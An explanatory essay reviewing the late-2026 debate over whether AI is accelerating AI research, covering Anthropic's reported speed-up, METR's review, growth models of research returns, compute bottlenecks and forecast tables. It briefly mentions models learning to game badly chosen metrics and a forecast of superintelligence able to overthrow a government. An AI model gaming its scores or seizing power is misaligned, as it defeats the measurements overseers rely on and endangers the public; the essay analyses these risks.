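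In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic sells AI, so it has reason to advertise how well its models do research, but it also had a reason to stay below a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy comes into force once progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

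*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that statement as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. No available method could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was defensible as arithmetic but misled readers about how close the company was to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

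### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. Suppose each source used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling itself.
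2. **From better methods to labour.** Finding methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important in a standard production function, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. **From the start of the year to now.** Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. Keeping the new pace therefore takes more and more help, and Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

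Cotra describes this as every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much more than a company would get from hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports are unreliable and the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour has an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate at which methods improve would take about 5 times as much labour, and with 0.3 it would take about 39 times as much.

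Even so, the calculation helps explain how a large gain in execution can yield a modest gain in progress. As in Weitzman's model, testing is the bottleneck, because faster researchers still have to wait for the cluster to run their experiments. And engineers who can test five versions of an idea in the time one used to take will find better methods, even if they come up with every idea themselves.

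AECI can't show how much of the thinking AI did, because it measures only the finished models, mostly on tasks with clear answers. The best evidence on this is a less publicised part of METR's findings. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. An outsider would need to know whether those signs involved an AI system choosing a problem, thinking of a method or merely finishing a long task without help, but Anthropic's redactions make that hard to find out.

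## Whether automated research would compound

A doubled pace of progress at one company could be the start of compounding or a one-time gain from better tools. Patel thinks compounding is close. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, at least most of a decade away, but by November AI's progress in mathematics had changed Patel's mind.

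### From mathematics to AI research

In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects something similar in AI research, and the argument has four steps:

1. Current models excel at well-defined problems with checkable answers.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. AI research will therefore go the way of mathematics, and within a couple of years, possibly months, models will be as good as the best human AI researchers.
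4. The methods they find will improve AI in general, so by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

Patel accepts Ord's point that models show little sign of asking powerful questions, but replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Good questions may also matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so settling a long list of arbitrary conjectures has limited value to them, whereas a company would get a better model by trying a long list of arbitrary changes to its training method and keeping the ones that helped.

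The third step is weaker than it looks, because a failed proof costs far less than a failed training run. OpenAI could give a model about 4,000 problems and publish the solutions that worked, but no company could afford 4,000 full-size training runs to see which changes helped. The comparison with mathematics works best for the parts of AI research that have quick and reliable tests, such as making a program run faster on a chip.

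### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that the hard part is defining the metrics. On this view, much of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into scores that a model can raise only by getting better at what they are meant to measure. If a company gets a score wrong, its models learn to game it, and fixing the problem later is expensive.

Patel replies that AI research already has good ways to score progress. These include a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also argues that general improvements in learning show up in many measurements at once, so researchers don't need a perfect one.

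These scores are useful but incomplete. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, so an automated researcher that tracked only this number would have seen little value in reasoning models. A company could raise the video-game score by training on thousands of games without making the model any quicker at learning a new job. A model trained on text from before 1700 would have even less to learn from than the models whose training text ends in the early twentieth century, which are already weak. Using many tests and keeping some secret makes the scores harder to game, but someone still has to notice when the tests stop measuring what matters. Wu's objection is therefore a good reason to expect people to stay involved for some time, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to stall, because a few good metrics can guide a very large number of experiments.

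Wu also doubts that AI can simply automate the data work. Patel answers that filtering text and producing synthetic data take no expertise beyond machine learning. This is plausible for pre-training but less convincing for tasks such as managing a company, where there are few records of the work to filter.

### Faster engineering with the same kind of model

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, partly agrees with Patel's argument. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years. Lambert also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pre-training research in two to three years, or at least the choice of architecture and data for today's kind of model.

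The disagreement is about what this would achieve. Lambert expects it to make experiments much easier without producing models that are "dramatically different in nature". Some of the gains are also limited, because a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Lambert expects agents to bring the software that runs models close to that maximum. After that, large savings would require designing new chips and models together, which takes longer.

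In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, is likely to be "lossy". His reasons are that the work AI can automate is too narrow, extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and AI can do little about shortages of resources or company politics. Lambert expects designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. If experiments take 60% of a project and thinking takes the other 40%, running the experiments ten times faster speeds up the project only about 2.2 times.

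This is a good argument against assuming that faster experiments mean equally fast progress. It is a weaker argument against models changing in nature, since a search for efficiency could happen to produce another advance as general as the transformer.

### Whether progress has sped up

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 27 September 2026) found no sign of runaway acceleration. Naam, a science-fiction author and technology forecaster, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

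Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. This undermines the claim that nothing had accelerated, but not the claim about the strength of the loop, because a company can double its pace once by giving everyone a better tool and then stay at the new pace or gradually fall back.

How much of the doubling came from AI is also in dispute. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

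Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, but if only labour does, it becomes about 2.1 times as fast. So if Tadepalli is right, part of the measured acceleration would disappear once Anthropic stopped adding chips.

### Problems that only the world supplies

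Even very fast AI research might not produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to practise most kinds of work. Programming is unusual because the programs in the training data are the work itself. For negotiating or running a company, the data mostly contain descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

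Reed argues that even if future systems can learn from far less data, this won't help if the relevant data don't exist. Simulation has a similar problem, because nobody knows how customers or rivals will react to something new until they do. Automatic grading can mislead even in programming. On SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted.

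Patel's best reply is that learning algorithms are general, as the transformer and reasoning models turned out to be. A system that learned unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do could pick up a new job by doing it. Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell a good general learner from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, disagrees, arguing in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* that people could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

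Reed's argument applies mostly to the last step of Patel's, from AI research to every other field. AI research is one of the few kinds of work for which a data centre supplies real problems and outcomes, since an agent can train a model and measure how well it works. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research and remain poor at many other jobs for years. Real AI companies also have customers, so they are less isolated than the data centre in the argument.

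### The condition for compounding

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, for example by running more copies of an automated researcher. But further improvements become harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Growth theorists write this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ.

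Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their effort yields less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

If automated researchers do all the work, R is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β+λ). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate therefore rises as A grows if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

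With λ = 0.6, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7% if β is 0.5 and lowers it by 19% if β is 0.9. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months when β is 0.5 and 7.4 months when β is 0.9. That difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. The tenth doubling takes about three months when β is 0.5 and more than three years when β is 0.9.

### Estimates of the returns to research

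Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. If r is above 1, progress speeds up. Dividing the historical growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research effort gives an estimate of r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed task rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies rises about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected.

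| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, later study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, so the data are consistent with either compounding or a slowdown. The estimates may also be too high for research on a fixed number of chips. Companies increased both staff and computing power for experiments, and if the extra computing power produced some of the gains, adding researchers alone would achieve less than estimated.

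Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more impressed by these figures. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. But the time also depends on the starting pace and the sizes of λ and β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is also 1.2, yet a tenfold speed-up would take nearly seven years.

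Using a single r also assumes that quantity can substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much work a chip does on tasks AI can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limits progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without enlarging the automated workforce.

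Compounding requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli puts the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

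The capability figure comes from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. The estimate assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are hard because they are long. Choosing a research problem may take an hour and still be harder to automate than a month of programming, so the estimate could be much too optimistic about the work that matters most to this debate.

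### Computing power for experiments

Weitzman's limit on testing would slow automated research less if researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing power, for instance by designing smaller experiments. Economists measure this ease as the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is near zero, adding researchers without adding computing power achieves almost nothing, like hiring a tenth driver for nine taxis.

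Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, and get opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, researchers can easily substitute for computing power, so compounding could continue without more chips. When they account for experiments that grow with the largest models, the elasticity falls to about zero, meaning researchers can barely substitute for computing power. They had little data, particularly on how much computing power companies use for research.

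Greenblatt's formula falls between these extremes. With the same computing power, a hundred times as much labour makes progress about 12.6 times as fast. This limit on labour is still enough to reverse the earlier example of compounding. If research effort has an exponent of 0.6 and labour accounts for only 55% of that exponent, λ falls from 0.6 to 0.33. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A then lowers the growth rate by 11% instead of raising it by 7%.

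The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Small experiments can be misleading because a method's advantage may grow with scale, as the transformer's did over older networks. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these extrapolations. They also cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Such predictions would save computing power otherwise used to test ideas that fail.

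Automated researchers also need chips to run. According to Patel, the top tenth of OpenAI researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to split them between running automated researchers and running experiments.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against a near-term shortage of computing power. However, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. We also can't tell from a year in which a company keeps adding chips what would happen if it stopped adding them.

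### New parts and used-up combinations

Recombination affects β in two opposite ways. Each new result gives researchers another part to combine with the rest, which makes further improvements easier to find. But it also uses up an opportunity. To take one of Tadepalli's examples, researchers can discover only once that removing duplicated text from web data improves a model. If new parts arrive more slowly than researchers use up the good combinations, β rises.

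Combinations that once failed can also start to work when their parts improve, as happened with reasoning models, so the supply of useful combinations could partly refill while researchers use it up.

A superhuman ability to connect existing work could produce a large burst of progress without compounding. An automated researcher that has read everything may start with a backlog of combinations that people overlooked. If there were 50, and each cut the computing needed for training by 5%, together they would cut it by 92%, a thirteenfold gain. If the system found them all in a few months, progress would look explosive, but it would slow down again unless those gains also supplied new ideas to combine or made the system better at finding combinations.

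Historical estimates of r include both effects, but only for human researchers, who read a small part of the literature and leave many ideas untested. We can't tell from these estimates whether an AI system would use up the easy combinations sooner or find good ones that people would never have reached.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasters often have different milestones in mind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two, the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI. A company would rather rely on the first alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is better than the best experts at virtually every task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the same terms but is less confident about the dates.

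The table lists forecasts from late 2026. The September figures come from guests on Patel's podcast, as summarized by an AI model at Lambert's request. The 27 November forecasts come from a discussion Patel hosted. Several forecasts explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September | Charlie O'Neill | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work in 5–10 years |
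| September | John Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work in 3–4 years |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |
| 13 November | Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| 16 November | Paul Christiano | One-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
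| 18 November | Mowshowitz | Less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| 27 November | Daniel Kokotajlo | More than 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| 27 November | Ege Erdil | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, disagree mainly about whether automated research would compound on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect such a feedback loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and will probably speed up progress a lot. Erdil's two figures are consistent, because someone can give an explosion a 20% chance and expect slow progress otherwise.

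Many of the November forecasts are not independent. Patel cites METR's report, and Lifland and colleagues say it influenced them more than any other source. They infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the figure would be below 1.5, and they would have much less reason to update their forecast.

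The same group's record shows how quickly such forecasts move. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's forecasts, but in November the group moved them sharply forward. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that can move this much in three months is a poor basis for detailed plans.

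Forecasts help make disagreements precise and show which evidence changes people's minds, but they add no evidence about whether research compounds. Even the outcome will settle only part of the disagreement. If Kokotajlo's forecast is read as a 50% chance that AI better than any human expert arrives before 2029, and Erdil's as a 20% chance, its arrival by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.5 to 1, while its absence would favour Erdil's by only 1.6 to 1. The date also wouldn't show the cause, since such a system could come from recombining known methods, from a new idea, or simply from many more chips.
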